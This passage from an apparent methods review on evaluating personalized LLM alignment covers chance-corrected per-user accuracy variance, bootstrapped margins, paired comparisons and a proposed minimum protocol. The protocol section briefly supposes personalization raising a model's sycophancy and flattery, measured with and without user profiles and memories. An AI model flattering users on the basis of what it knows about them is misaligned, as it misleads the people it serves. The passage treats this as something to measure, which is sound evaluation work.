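*PAFO* tested each Personal-LLM user on only 20 pairs, so this correction noticeably changes its results. Its method had a mean accuracy of 88.7% and a coefficient of variation of 0.133. At that accuracy, a model that served everyone equally well would still show a coefficient of about 0.08 by chance. The correction lowers the method's coefficient to about 0.11 and the pooled model's from 0.19 to 0.17. *PAFO*'s method still looks fairer than the pooled model, but chance accounts for about a third of its reported variance.

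Researchers often calculate a margin of error by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test pairs many times and recalculating the result. Resampling adds random error to what is already in the data, so Lum and colleagues use a double correction, which subtracts nearly twice as much from each resampled variance as the simple correction does. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. The 95% intervals never included zero without a correction or with the simple one, but they did 99.7% of the time with the double correction.

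The lowest score needs another approach, because selecting the worst result also selects for bad luck. Researchers can divide each user's test pairs in half, use one half to identify the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy, and report that group's accuracy on the other half. They should also compare methods on the same pairs. Suppose two methods get 80 and 74 of a user's 100 pairs right. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. If they are compared pair by pair and the methods gave different answers on only ten pairs, the margin is about 6 points.

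Dong and colleagues don't report margins of error or the number of test pairs per user. The 14-point gap between the separate models and Personalized RM for user 8 would exceed chance with at least about 90 pairs, and Personal-LLM is large enough to supply them. But more test pairs can't remove differences between training runs. Rezk and colleagues report PReF's accuracy on TL;DR as 65% plus or minus 8 points, and a method that varies that much needs several runs before it can be ranked.

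### A minimum protocol

A study of personalized alignment should compare each new method with the unmodified model, a pooled model trained on the same data, and a separate model for each user. It should also run the new method with another user's profile or choices, because any gain that remains doesn't come from fitting the individual user. For systems that use both a profile and stored memories, Wang and colleagues test four versions: neither, only the profile, only the memories, and both. If the profile alone raises sycophancy by 5 points, the memories alone by 8, and both together by 25, then 12 points come from the combination. Comparing only the versions with both and neither would not show this.

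The measures should cover at least the following, all on the same trained systems:

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Ranking accuracy, as a mean and for every user |
| Written responses | Users' own blind ratings, compared with the pooled model |
| Fairness | Accuracy of the worst-served tenth of users, and the corrected variance |
| Safety and general ability | Harmful requests, harmless requests and reasoning questions, before and after personalization |
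| Effects of user information | Flattery, misused details, privacy and factual errors, with and without the information |
| New users | Accuracy after 10, 30 and 100 choices, and the point at which the method beats the pooled model |

At least one dataset should come from real people, with some questions repeated to measure how consistently they answer. A synthetic dataset with an adjustable level of disagreement is also useful. Measuring one user's accuracy with a margin of 5 points takes about 250 test pairs if the accuracy is 80%. Few people will answer that many questions, so studies with less data should report results for groups of users rather than individuals.

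Before running the experiment, researchers should write down the primary measure, the minimum standards and the rule for choosing. Afterwards, they should publish every planned measure with its margin of error, the results of each training run, and anonymized scores for each user with the number of test pairs, so that others can apply different weights. They should also publish the cases where a method failed to run or produced nonsense. As *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* points out, leaving out failures on the hardest data can make a method look better than it is.
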